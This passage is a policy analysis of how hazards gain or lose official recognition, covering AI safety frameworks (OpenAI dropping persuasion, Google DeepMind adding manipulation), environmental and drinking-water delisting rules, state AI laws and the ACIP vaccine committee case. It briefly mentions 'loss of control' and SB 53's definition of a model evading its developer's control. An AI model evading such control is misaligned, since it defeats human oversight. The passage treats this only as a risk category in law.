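The final code, of July 2025, partly answered them. It lists weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation as the four risks that every signatory with a covered model must assess. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more room to conclude that a model poses none. Discrimination, previously a named category, therefore became a risk that a company must consider but may then set aside.

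One argument for this result is that the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models, and discrimination doesn't require those capabilities. A much weaker model can discriminate when a bank or employer uses it to screen people. Other European laws also prohibit discrimination. But the argument is weaker if thousands of employers use the same model, because its biases can affect many more applicants than any one recruiter's prejudices, and the employers may not be able to detect them.

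Discrimination never had official status under the code because the drafters demoted it before adoption, so this was strictly a failed listing rather than a reversal. The drafting procedure was the most open of any described here, with published drafts and repeated rounds of comments.

### Persuasion at OpenAI, manipulation at Google

An AI developer's safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first version, in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The version of April 15, 2025 tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the list and moved nuclear and radiological weapons and several kinds of autonomous behavior to a lower tier for further research.

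OpenAI made the decision itself and published its reasons. It would track a capability only if the resulting harm was plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either sudden or irreversible. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and said it would address it through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

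These criteria are reasonable for catastrophes, and to OpenAI's credit, they would apply equally to a proposed new category. But they suit explosions and epidemics better than gradual harm. Widespread manipulation could seriously damage an election without killing anyone, and the damage would be hard to express in dollars. The change also removed a limit on releases. Under the old framework, a model rated "high" risk for persuasion could not be released unless safeguards lowered the rating, and OpenAI had rated several models, including GPT-4o, "medium." Usage rules can restrict what customers do with a persuasive model, but they do not set a level of persuasiveness at which the company must withhold it.

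Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its framework. It defined this as the misuse of a model's powers to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. Two leading companies had looked at much the same research and disagreed about whether the hazard belonged on the list. Google DeepMind's decision undermines the idea that nobody could measure the risk well enough to track it, though it doesn't prove that the company's tests work.

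OpenAI has not escaped the category either. It signed the EU code, which requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

### The case for shorter lists

The administration mainly argues that government should be neutral about ideas. Fortune (2025) reported that its plan aimed to limit federal contracts to AI developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes a similar demand that these systems reflect "truth rather than social engineering agendas". The argument is strongest for misinformation, because someone has to decide which statements are false, officials sometimes get this wrong, and a company that wants government contracts may treat a voluntary federal framework as an order. On this view, NIST should leave contested claims to public debate.

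That is a serious reason to write a misinformation category carefully. It could cover fake accounts, forged recordings and automated deception, but not opinions. It is a weaker reason to stop naming the hazard, and the administration has not applied it consistently. The Action Plan told NIST to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, and CAISI has published results on DeepSeek under the heading "DeepSeek Models Advance CCP Narratives". NIST is also developing tests to help forensic examiners detect AI-generated fakes in court evidence. The government evidently still believes that AI can spread false and politically slanted content, and that the government can measure some of it.

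Officials in both countries also argued for a focus on security. An institute with limited staff cannot study everything, and weapons and cyberattacks could kill many people or disable essential services. Governments have secret information about these dangers that universities and companies lack, so it makes sense for a public institute to start there. This argument justifies ranking the hazards, but it has little bearing on whether bias is harmless, and neither government offered evidence that it is.

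The last argument for dropping categories is that other rules already cover them. Anti-discrimination law applies to employers who use AI, environmental agencies deal with power plants, and companies have their own rules on political manipulation. A developer might reasonably prefer one set of instructions per problem. But the argument holds only if the other institution does its job. An administration cannot consistently remove climate change from an AI framework because environmental agencies handle it and also repeal the finding those agencies relied on. The NIST edits are even harder to present as relief from regulation, since nobody had to follow the framework. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) observes that the United States had little AI red tape to remove.

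### Do AI categories fall more easily?

Most of these methods have close counterparts in the climate and health cases.

| Method | Climate or health | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the instrument | EPA withdraws the endangerment finding | Trump revokes the 2023 order |
| Narrow what qualifies | EPA reads "air pollution" to exclude global warming | OpenAI adopts criteria that exclude persuasion |
| Change the words | EPA replaces "climate change" with "weather variability" | The White House tells NIST to delete three subjects |
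| Stop measuring | EPA stops putting a value on deaths from soot | The British institute turns away from bias |

One explanation for why AI risk categories have lost their status is that most of them are in documents that a single official or company can rewrite. The timing supports this, since the president revoked the 2023 order with a signature on his first day, while withdrawing the endangerment finding took more than a year. Nobody had to answer public comments before renaming an institute or dropping persuasion as a risk category.

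Misinformation was easy to remove because of the kind of document that listed it, which has little to do with AI. EPA rewrote its page on the causes of climate change just as easily. If Congress had listed misinformation as a risk in a statute, as it listed sesame as an allergen, the White House could not have told NIST to erase it.

The type of instrument also doesn't explain which categories lost ground. Biological weapons and cyberattacks were listed in the same revoked order, voluntary guides and company policies as those categories, and were covered by the same institutes, yet they survived or quickly returned. Bias, misinformation and environmental damage did worse because the people in charge objected to them or ranked them lower. Persuasion did worse because OpenAI's new criteria favored sudden, measurable catastrophes. A weak instrument only makes it quicker for officials to remove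 a hazard they already want to remove.

Risk categories in a weak instrument are not always removed quickly. NIST could have revised its framework from the day it was instructed to, but more than a year later it had not published a revision. Agencies need staff and time to rewrite a technical document, and companies that have built their procedures around the old one may prefer few changes. These obstacles offer no lasting protection, because an administration that cares enough can overcome them.

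Listing a hazard in several places helps most when different people control the lists. OpenAI could drop persuasion from its own framework, but not from Google DeepMind's or the European code. The misinformation entry is more vulnerable to removal, even though it also appears in a document separate from the main NIST framework, because NIST controls both documents and answers to the president.

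## Protection by statute and required procedure

People who want a hazard's official recognition to outlast an administration often propose to "put it in law". That can mean naming the hazard in a statute, setting conditions for removing it, or letting outsiders sue an agency that removes it improperly. A law can provide one of these protections without the others. Congress named sesame in its definition of a major allergen and gave FDA no power to remove it. Congress named no greenhouse gas in section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act, the basis of the endangerment finding, and set no test there for withdrawing a finding, although people can sue over a withdrawal.

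### A list with a test for removal

Section 112 of the same Act provides all three protections. It covers hazardous air pollutants such as benzene, asbestos and mercury compounds. Congress at first let EPA decide which substances to list. In 18 years EPA listed eight and set standards for seven of them, as the D.C. Circuit recounted in *State of New Jersey v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008). In 1990 Congress wrote a list of 189 substances and groups of substances into the Act.

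Anyone may petition EPA to add a substance to the list or remove one, and EPA must publish a decision with reasons within 18 months. The U.S. Code requires EPA to delete a substance if it has "adequate data" to determine that the substance "may not reasonably be anticipated to cause any adverse effects". EPA must add a substance that is known to cause such effects or can reasonably be expected to. Both decisions depend on whether the substance does harm, so EPA cannot remove a substance because compliance is expensive or policy has changed. If the data are insufficient to decide, the list stays as it is.

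EPA's *Amendments to the List of Hazardous Air Pollutants* records four removals since 1990, the last in 2005. Two were substances listed individually: caprolactam, which is used to make nylon, and the solvent methyl ethyl ketone. EPA removed the other two from a broad entry for glycol ethers. Congress itself deleted hydrogen sulfide in 1991 because the substance had been included by mistake.

The small number of removals could mean that the test is strict, or that Congress chose substances that really are dangerous. EPA has also refused some petitions, including one to remove methanol, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that refusal in 2002, according to Past Paper Hero's case summary, *Am. Forest & Paper Ass'n, Inc. v. EPA*. In 2024 EPA refused to take combustion turbines off the separate list of industries that section 112 covers. In both cases industry wanted a removal that the agency opposed,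 but the test matters more when the agency itself wants the removal.

The list also grows slowly. EPA has added one substance since 1990, the solvent 1-bromopropane, which it listed in 2022, more than ten years after the first petition.

### How the test stopped EPA in 2008

In 2005 EPA tried to stop regulating power plants, the country's largest source of mercury pollution, under section 112. Congress had treated these plants separately in 1990, telling EPA to study them first and to regulate them under the section if it found this "appropriate and necessary". EPA made that finding in December 2000 and listed coal- and oil-fired plants. Under the next administration it reversed the finding, took the plants off the list and created a cap-and-trade system for mercury under another section.

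Congress had set a test for removing "any source category", meaning any type of polluting facility. For mercury, EPA had to determine that no plant in the category had emissions above a level that protects public health "with an ample margin of safety". EPA conceded it had never done so. It argued that because it could list the plants by finding regulation appropriate, it could remove them at any time by finding the opposite. The D.C. Circuit disagreed and struck down both the removal and the trading system, without needing to decide whether EPA had good reasons for changing its mind.

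EPA tried to remove the plants from the list by reinterpreting the statute, as it did to repeal the endangerment finding in 2026. It failed because Congress had specified what a removal required. The judges found the text clear, so the later end of *Chevron* deference does not weaken their ruling. The ruling also restrained a later administration. In 2020 EPA again concluded that regulating the plants' toxic emissions was not "appropriate and necessary", but it acknowledged that the 2008 ruling kept the plants on the list, and it left their emission limits in place.

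The test protects a listing better than it protects the duties that follow from it. Section 112 also lets the president exempt a facility for up to two years at a time if the technology to comply is unavailable and national security favors an exemption. In April 2025 President Trump used this power to exempt dozens of coal plants from stricter limits that EPA had adopted the year before, though mercury remained a listed pollutant and the plants a listed source.

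### The ban on weaker drinking water limits

Congress put an anti-backsliding clause in the Safe Drinking Water Act. EPA must review each drinking water standard at least every six years, and any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". The clause is now being put to a hard test over PFAS, long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in nonstick coatings, firefighting foam and many other products.

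In April 2024 EPA limited six PFAS in drinking water. It allowed 4 parts per trillion each of PFOA and PFOS, the two best known, and 10 parts per trillion each of PFHxS, PFNA and GenX. The sixth, PFBS, counted only toward a combined limit for mixtures. In May 2026 EPA proposed to give some water systems two more years to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, and to remove the other limits.

EPA wrote in *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) that the proposal is "not based on any reassessment of the substantive findings", and it did not ask for comments on the health risks. The removal would therefore be a reversal. EPA estimates that dropping the PFHxS limit would save $11.6 million a year and forgo $6.7 million in benefits, but it lacked the data to make comparable estimates for the other chemicals.

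EPA argues that its previous leaders used the wrong procedure. The Act requires EPA to take comments both on its decision whether to regulate a contaminant and on the limit itself. EPA may publish the proposed limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate". In 2024 it interpreted this phrase to include a preliminary determination, so it proposed both steps together and finalized both after a single comment period. It now says the phrase means only the final determination, which would require two comment periods in sequence.

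The text supports the new reading well, because the same phrase appears earlier in the same sentence, where it clearly refers to the final determination. EPA followed the two-step sequence for PFOA and PFOS, which is why it is keeping those limits. The older reading has a practical advantage. EPA argued in 2024 that people can comment more usefully on whether to regulate a chemical if they can see the proposed limit, as Vargas (2026) explains in *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*, an analysis for Harvard's environmental law program.

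Even if EPA is right about the procedure, it must still overcome the anti-backsliding clause. It first argues that the clause protects only lawful standards. The clause does not preserve a standard that a court strikes down as unlawful, and EPA says the same should hold when the agency itself concludes that it broke the law. But a new administration often has a stake in the policy, and a court does not. If an agency can escape the clause by declaring an earlier standard unlawful, the clause restrains only administrations that cannot find a plausible legal mistake in that standard.

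EPA's second argument is that removing the limits would not reduce protection, because water systems do not have to meet them until 2029. It compares the proposal with the protection people have today, when no limit is enforceable. An earlier D.C. Circuit decision gives this some support, since it referred to the protection that a limit "actually provides". But the law gives water systems up to five years to comply, according to Eric Olson of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), quoted by KEYT, and a presidential term lasts four. On EPA's reading, a new administration could often remove its predecessor's standards before the clause began to protect them. NRDC, which is a party to the litigation, argues in *What to Expect in Key EPA Cases on PFAS and Lead* that EPA cannot legally repeal or weaken a drinking water standard.

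EPA must also show that its situation differs from the one in *NRDC v. Regan*, the 2023 ruling that the agency could not withdraw a decision to regulate a contaminant. The contaminant was perchlorate, a chemical used in rocket fuel. Judge Sentelle (2023) recounted in the court's opinion that EPA decided to regulate it in 2011, never issued a limit, and withdrew the decision in 2020. The Biden administration kept the withdrawal, according to ASDWA's *US Court of Appeals Decision Mandates SDWA Regulation for Perchlorate* (2023). The law firm Holland & Knight (2023) reported that one of the three judges preferred a narrower ground, that EPA had relied on selectively updated data.

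EPA says the perchlorate ruling does not apply because that withdrawal rested on new scientific information, whereas the PFAS withdrawal corrects a legal error. Under that reading, the Act would have the odd effect of preventing EPA from withdrawing a determination when the evidence changes but allowing it to do so when the agency's legal interpretation changes.

Vargas identifies a narrower remedy. EPA could withdraw the four limits but keep its determinations to regulate, because its argument concerns how early it may propose a limit. The Supreme Court faulted the Department of Homeland Security for ignoring a similar option when it ended the program for immigrants who arrived as children. If the PFAS determinations survived, EPA would presumably have to propose new limits, a duty it avoids by withdrawing both the determinations and the existing limits.

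EPA first tried to remove the limits without a comment period by asking the D.C. Circuit in September 2025 to strike them down, in a case utilities and industry groups had already brought against the 2024 rule. The court refused in January 2026 because the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Bloomberg Law, *Court Denies EPA Bid to Drop Four PFAS Drinking Water Limits*, 2026). In March it also refused to set aside that part of the case while EPA worked on a repeal (Bloomberg Law, *Court Denies EPA Motion to Sever Four PFAS Limits From Lawsuit*, 2026).

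Those two refusals are the latest rulings on the limits. The judges heard oral argument on September 18, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, and have not yet decided the case. EPA had not finalized either proposal by November 21, according to Jones's *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (2026). The limits therefore remain law, although, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, EPA now agrees with the challengers that it adopted them unlawfully. If the court also agrees, it could strike them down without interpreting the anti-backsliding clause.

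### The duty to give reasons

Under *State Farm* and *FCC v. Fox*, an agency must give good reasons for a repeal even where Congress has set no conditions for removal. This duty can keep a question open long enough for Congress to settle it. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court sent the repeal of the rule on automatic restraints back to the government for a better explanation, but did not order the rule restored. In 1984 the Transportation Department issued a new rule that phased in automatic restraints, and in 1991 Congress required airbags in new cars and light trucks.

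Legal challenges to the first Trump administration's agency actions, many of them rollbacks, provide a larger sample. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University counted the outcomes. In March 2019 the Washington Post reported from this count that the administration had won about 6 percent of its cases, compared with a usual government rate of about 70 percent. In the institute's later counts, after the term had ended, the administration's win rate was somewhat more than a fifth. The administration lost many of the early cases because agencies had skipped required steps, for example by suspending a rule without taking public comments.

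These figures exaggerate how well judicial review protects recognized hazards. Opponents chose which actions to challenge and often where to sue, so the cases are not a fair sample of all rollbacks. The institute counted a case as a loss if the agency withdrew its action after someone sued. The tally also includes immigration and other subjects unrelated to hazards. An agency that loses because it explained its action poorly can usually try again with a better explanation. In several cases the 2020 election, rather than the ruling, ended the attempt.

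Some rollbacks survived court challenges. In July 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld a first-term EPA policy on when changes to a major pollution source require a new review. The judges found the policy consistent with the Clean Air Act and not arbitrary, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*. They did not rule out later lawsuits over individual cases, Guillén (2026) reported in *DC Circuit upholds Pruitt-era EPA air permitting policy*.

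Agencies also learn from their defeats. EPA took comments before it withdrew the endangerment finding, answered them at length, and offered five legal grounds in case some failed. A duty to give reasons works best against a careless agency, while it mostly delays a careful one and creates a public record that later officials and judges can use.

### Locks that keep a hazard out

Congress can also make it harder to restore a protection. In November 2000 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a rule on ergonomics, the design of work to fit the human body. It would have required employers to address jobs that caused back injuries and repetitive strain. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $4.5 billion a year and save $9.1 billion, while business groups predicted far higher costs.

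Congress canceled the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's ergonomics rule in March 2001 under the Congressional Review Act, by 56 votes to 44 in the Senate and 223 to 206 in the House. President George W. Bush signed the resolution that month. It was the first successful use of the act, which bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a later law authorizes it.

OSHA has not issued a new ergonomics rule, and nobody knows exactly how different one would have to be from the canceled rule. The cancellation has lasted through four changes of party in the White House. OSHA still publishes voluntary guidelines, and it can cite employers under their general duty to keep workplaces free of serious recognized hazards. The government therefore still recognizes ergonomic injuries as a hazard, but the tools it uses to address them are weaker and less specific.

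Congress can cancel a recent rule by simple majorities, with limited debate in the Senate. But the agency then needs a new law to authorize a similar rule, and that law usually needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. This restriction is weaker if another statute requires the agency to act. In 2017 Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The Dodd-Frank Act still required a rule on the subject, so the commission issued a different version in 2020. No statute similarly required OSHA to issue a rule on ergonomics.

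The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require reports from developers of powerful AI models faced the same danger. If the department had finished the rule in the last months of the Biden administration, the next Congress could have canceled it and barred a substantially similar one. A rushed regulation can therefore leave a hazard harder to regulate than it was before.

### What the AI laws name

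The closest AI equivalent to the Clean Air Act's list of pollutants is in the EU's AI Act, which lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, education, credit, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. Under article 7, the European Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and if removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. The first condition resembles the American test for delisting a pollutant, and the second resembles an anti-backsliding clause.

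To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as a use already on the list. A use with a significant but smaller risk therefore keeps its current status, whether listed or unlisted. This does not fully meet the rule that the same kind of reason should govern listing and removal, although both decisions depend on risk.

The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can veto a removal. A member government can also challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocacy groups would find it harder to sue, because private parties generally have to show that an EU measure affects them directly. American environmental groups face a similar requirement, but they have often met it by finding one of their own members who lives near the pollution.

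Three American states have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 is similar, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

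| Law | Harms it names | Harms it leaves out | Who can remove one |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Threats to health, safety and rights in eight areas of use | Weapons, environmental damage, most misinformation | The Commission under article 7, or EU legislators |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Social scoring, harmful manipulation and others | Harms from practices that are not banned | EU legislators |
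| California's SB 53 | Catastrophes involving weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, or loss of control | Discrimination, misinformation, environmental damage, gradual or smaller harms | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Catastrophes, much as in California | Much the same as in California | Each state's legislature |

The state laws mainly protect the categories that needed protection least, such as weapons and cyber risks, for which the federal government still tests models. They don't cover bias, misinformation or environmental damage, which the federal government has turned away from. Loss of control is the exception, since the states recognize it more clearly than the federal government does. Other statutes cover some of the harms these laws omit. For instance, Illinois has amended its Human Rights Act to forbid employers from using AI in ways that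 discriminate.

None of the three state laws needs a removal test, because no agency has the power to drop a harm. In California, the Department of Technology may only recommend changes to certain definitions. Enforcement is weaker, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the duties could lapse in practice if an attorney general lost interest. Employees can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger, but members of the public cannot sue a developer for ignoring the law.

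SB 53 also requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. OpenAI gave its reasons voluntarily when it dropped the persuasion category in 2025, but today it would have to. No court would review whether those reasons were good, though courts do review the reasons agencies give. Illinois adds an outside check by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

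### What a legislature can still undo

A removal test binds an agency, but the legislature that wrote the test can change it. For example, an EU amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI less than two years after the Act entered into force, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Article 7 did not prevent the delay because its conditions apply when the Commission removes a use, not when legislators change a date.

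The same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. A legislature that can weaken a law can also extend it to a hazard its drafters missed. If the law had been impossible to amend, neither change could have been made.

Both the postponement and the PFAS proposal came before companies or utilities had to comply. At that stage few have spent much on compliance, and nobody can point to harm the rule has prevented. A recognized hazard is probably most vulnerable to reversal in those first years, so long transition periods, which help companies prepare, also give opponents time to seek one.

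*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found that 62 percent of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated, and that political turnover was one of the main causes. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic program established between 1971 and 2003. It found that programs were more likely to be cut or ended when the party balance in Congress had shifted away from that of the enacting Congress.

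This evidence shows that putting something in a statute does not make it permanent, but it is less useful for estimating how long a listed hazard will last. Lewis's sample included many agencies that presidents or department heads had created without Congress, so the 62 percent is not a failure rate for statutes. Programs also need money every year, which gives Congress regular occasions to end them, whereas a pollutant stays listed without an annual vote. The staff who enforce the listing do still need a budget.

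The studies suggest that a law is safer if both parties supported it. President George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the 1990 pollutant list after a Democratic Congress passed it by large majorities. A Republican Congress passed the anti-backsliding clause for drinking water in 1996, and President Clinton, a Democrat, signed it. Neither party could easily present these provisions as the other's project.

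Repeal also requires legislators to vote in public, and usually requires 60 senators to let the bill proceed. EPA's leaders could withdraw the endangerment finding without a vote in Congress to leave greenhouse gases unregulated. Legislators who want to avoid such a vote have less visible options, such as postponing the duties or cutting the enforcement budget, and no removal test or anti-backsliding clause described here would stop them. A federal law could also override the three state AI laws without repealing them.

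## Protection by independent science bodies

A legal test for removing a hazard from a list usually depends on a scientific finding, which is unreliable if the officials who want the removal also choose the scientists. AI policy proposals therefore often include an independent panel of experts.

A panel can be independent in some respects and dependent in others, so it helps to ask about each one separately:

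1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. Who pays?
3. Who chooses the questions?
4. Must the government ask for advice before it acts?
5. What does the law require once the panel has given its advice?

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), which advises the CDC on vaccines, has unusual legal weight, but its members have almost no job security. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 of them.

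### A committee written into other laws

The US Surgeon General set up the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) in 1964. Its work groups review the evidence, the committee votes in public, and CDC's director adopts, changes or rejects its recommendations. No specific statute governs how CDC produces its vaccine schedule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*. But Congress has tied insurance coverage and federal funding to the committee's advice. Private insurers must cover the vaccines it recommends at no charge to the patient, and Medicaid must cover them too. Veterans' benefits follow its adult schedule, and a federal program buys vaccines for low-income children from a list the committee draws up.

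CDC recommends most childhood vaccines as "routine", meaning doctors give them unless there is a reason not to. It recommends "shared clinical decision-making" for a few, in which the doctor and the family decide case by case, with no default. Before 2025, CDC had put only four vaccines in this category, each for particular ages and risk groups.

The health secretary appoints ACIP's members, and the secretary's department pays for its work. The main legal limit on the secretary's choice is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), which covers panels that agencies set up or use to obtain outside advice. FACA requires open meetings and public records. A panel's membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view and suited to the panel's job, and neither the appointing official nor any special interest may inappropriately influence the panel. The act does not protect members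 from dismissal or oblige an agency to follow their advice.

### New members and new advice

When Kennedy dismissed the old members, he said the committee would "no longer function as a rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel*. He named the first replacements two days later and added others in September, January and February. His department also removed representatives of medical societies from the work groups, calling the societies special interest groups.

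Official advice changed five times in eight months. ACIP voted on three of the changes, and Kennedy and CDC made the other two without it.

| Date | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Kennedy, without ACIP | CDC stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines in pregnancy and made them a case-by-case decision for healthy children |
| June 2025 | The new ACIP | Flu vaccines should no longer contain the preservative thimerosal |
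| September 2025 | The new ACIP | COVID-19 vaccines became a case-by-case decision for adults and children |
| December 2025 | The new ACIP, by 8 votes to 3 | Hepatitis B vaccination, including the dose at birth, became a case-by-case decision for babies whose mothers test negative |
| January 2026 | CDC's acting director, without ACIP | The number of routine childhood vaccinations fell from 17 to 11 |

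The January change was the largest. In December, President Trump had told the health department to bring the childhood schedule closer to those of other developed countries. Acting on a recommendation from the heads of the National Institutes of Health, FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, CDC's acting director, Jim O'Neill, then issued a memo. He cited discussions with health officials in Japan, Germany and Denmark. Under the memo, CDC would recommend protection against dengue and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) only for high-risk children. Vaccination against flu, COVID-19 and rotavirus would become a case-by-case decision. Hepatitis and meningococcal vaccines would fall partly into each category.

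CDC still treats hepatitis B as a dangerous infection and changed only its advice on how to protect children from it. The government did not withdraw its recognition of any of these diseases as a hazard, so the case is an imperfect match for the endangerment finding. It is still the clearest recent example of an official changing a panel's conclusions by changing its members, and the same method would work on a panel that decides which hazards belong on a list.

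Comparing vaccine schedules across countries showed CDC what other governments recommend, but it provided no new evidence about a vaccine or a disease to explain the changes. Such comparisons are a sensible way to look for unnecessary vaccines, though a schedule that suits Denmark may not suit the United States. Countries differ in how common a disease is, how reliably they test pregnant women and how easily a family can see a doctor.

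### The March 2026 ruling

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over the COVID-19 decision, and they widened the case as the changes continued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy of the federal district court in Boston suspended the January memo, the appointments of 13 of the committee's 15 members, and all the votes those 13 had taken. The other two members joined after the groups filed their request. The ruling is preliminary and rests on Murphy's finding that the groups were likely to win.

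Murphy ruled on the memo first. Several statutes refer to ACIP's recommendations, and he concluded that these references would have no purpose unless CDC had to at least consider the committee's advice before changing the schedule. The government had relied on the health secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states, and argued that courts could not review how the secretary used it. When Murphy asked at a hearing whether courts could review a hypothetical CDC policy of sponsoring lunches where people could catch measles, the government's lawyer said they could not.

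The ruling on the memo did not depend on who sat on the committee. O'Neill bypassed ACIP even after Kennedy had replaced its members. The fourth question on the list, whether officials must ask for advice, therefore mattered as much here as the first.

Murphy judged whether the committee was fairly balanced by comparing its members' credentials with its purpose. He found that at most six of the 15 had meaningful experience with vaccines. The others included a psychiatrist, an emergency physician, a pediatric heart specialist and a professor of operations management. Many were experts in their own fields, he wrote, but the committee's charter specifies expertise in vaccines or immunization. Choosing new members had normally taken about two years and included a broad call for candidates and a review by a steering committee. Kennedy's first appointments took less than four months at the most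 generous count, and the government never explained why he had dropped the usual process.

This part of the ruling is less secure than it looks, because Murphy based much of his standard on documents that the health department controls. One is the committee's charter, which the secretary signs. Another is a "membership balance plan" that set out how the department would find and screen candidates. In December 2025, the government repealed the federal regulation that required agencies to have such a plan when they created or renewed an advisory committee. A secretary who rewrote both documents before making new appointments would be harder to challenge, although FACA's own balance requirement would still apply.

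Murphy did not suspend Kennedy's original order on COVID-19 vaccines. He thought it was probably either too preliminary for a court to review or already out of date because CDC had replaced it with its own changes.

### A narrow appeal and a committee that cannot meet

The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. In June its lawyers asked the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, to hear the case quickly. In *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, Woodward and Zorn (2026) acknowledged that the schedule in force before January 5 would continue whatever the court decided about the members.

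They mainly argue that appointing an adviser has no legal effect, and that doctors and patients cannot sue over who sits on the committee because they are affected only if CDC's director adopts a recommendation. The medical groups had made part of this argument earlier. When Murphy asked whether FACA still covered ACIP, they replied that it did because the committee only gives advice, which has no force until the director adopts it.

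The appeals court's own precedent supports the opposite conclusion. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler* (2020), it allowed a challenge to an EPA directive that had kept a class of scientists off the agency's advisory committees. Woodward and Zorn distinguish the case because EPA had put its policy in writing, while Kennedy only made a series of appointments. This difference matters legally because courts review definite actions, not general patterns of behavior, but relying on it would reward officials for not writing down their reasons.

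The judges seemed more troubled by the remedy. At the October 6 hearing, Chief Judge David Barron said of the suspension, "It's hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also describes the judges as puzzled by parts of the order. Murphy had rejected the medical groups' request to forbid the committee to meet and the government's request to suspend only as many members as needed to balance it. He thought the government's option would have had him picking the committee himself. But with 13 members suspended, ACIP has too few left to vote.

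By the October hearing, the committee had canceled two meetings since the ruling, and Raymond expected it to cancel a third, planned for October 21–23. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026), an article from the Infectious Diseases Society of America, described much the same situation on November 10. The appeal appears to still be undecided.

The standstill has preserved the older advice, but it also prevents ACIP from updating it. ACIP normally issues flu vaccine recommendations every summer. An FDA panel was to consider a new mRNA flu vaccine in June 2026, and if the FDA licenses it, insurers do not have to cover it until ACIP recommends it. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy*, described the whole process as stalled in late September.

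Both sides have contributed to this. Murphy left Kennedy free to appoint new members by the normal process, but the government says it fears that a court would block them too. A lawyer for the medical groups promised to challenge any appointment that skipped established procedure, according to *Vaccine lawsuit against Kennedy could reach Supreme Court*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. If the normal process really takes two years, it cannot quickly rebuild a committee that has to give advice every flu season.

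### The president's own list

The White House's *Realigning United States Core Childhood Vaccine Recommendations With Best Practices* sets out President Trump's May 2026 order for CDC and ACIP to review the health department's comparison of national childhood vaccine schedules and update the American one. ACIP could not act on the order. On August 10, the president signed another order that did not involve a committee.

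The White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) blames litigation for the delay and lists 11 diseases against which all children should be vaccinated. It sorts the other vaccines into the same two groups as the suspended January memo. It also recommends splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three shots once separate products exist in the United States, and giving childhood vaccines at separate visits as far as feasible. It recommends that states consider changing their school requirements to match.

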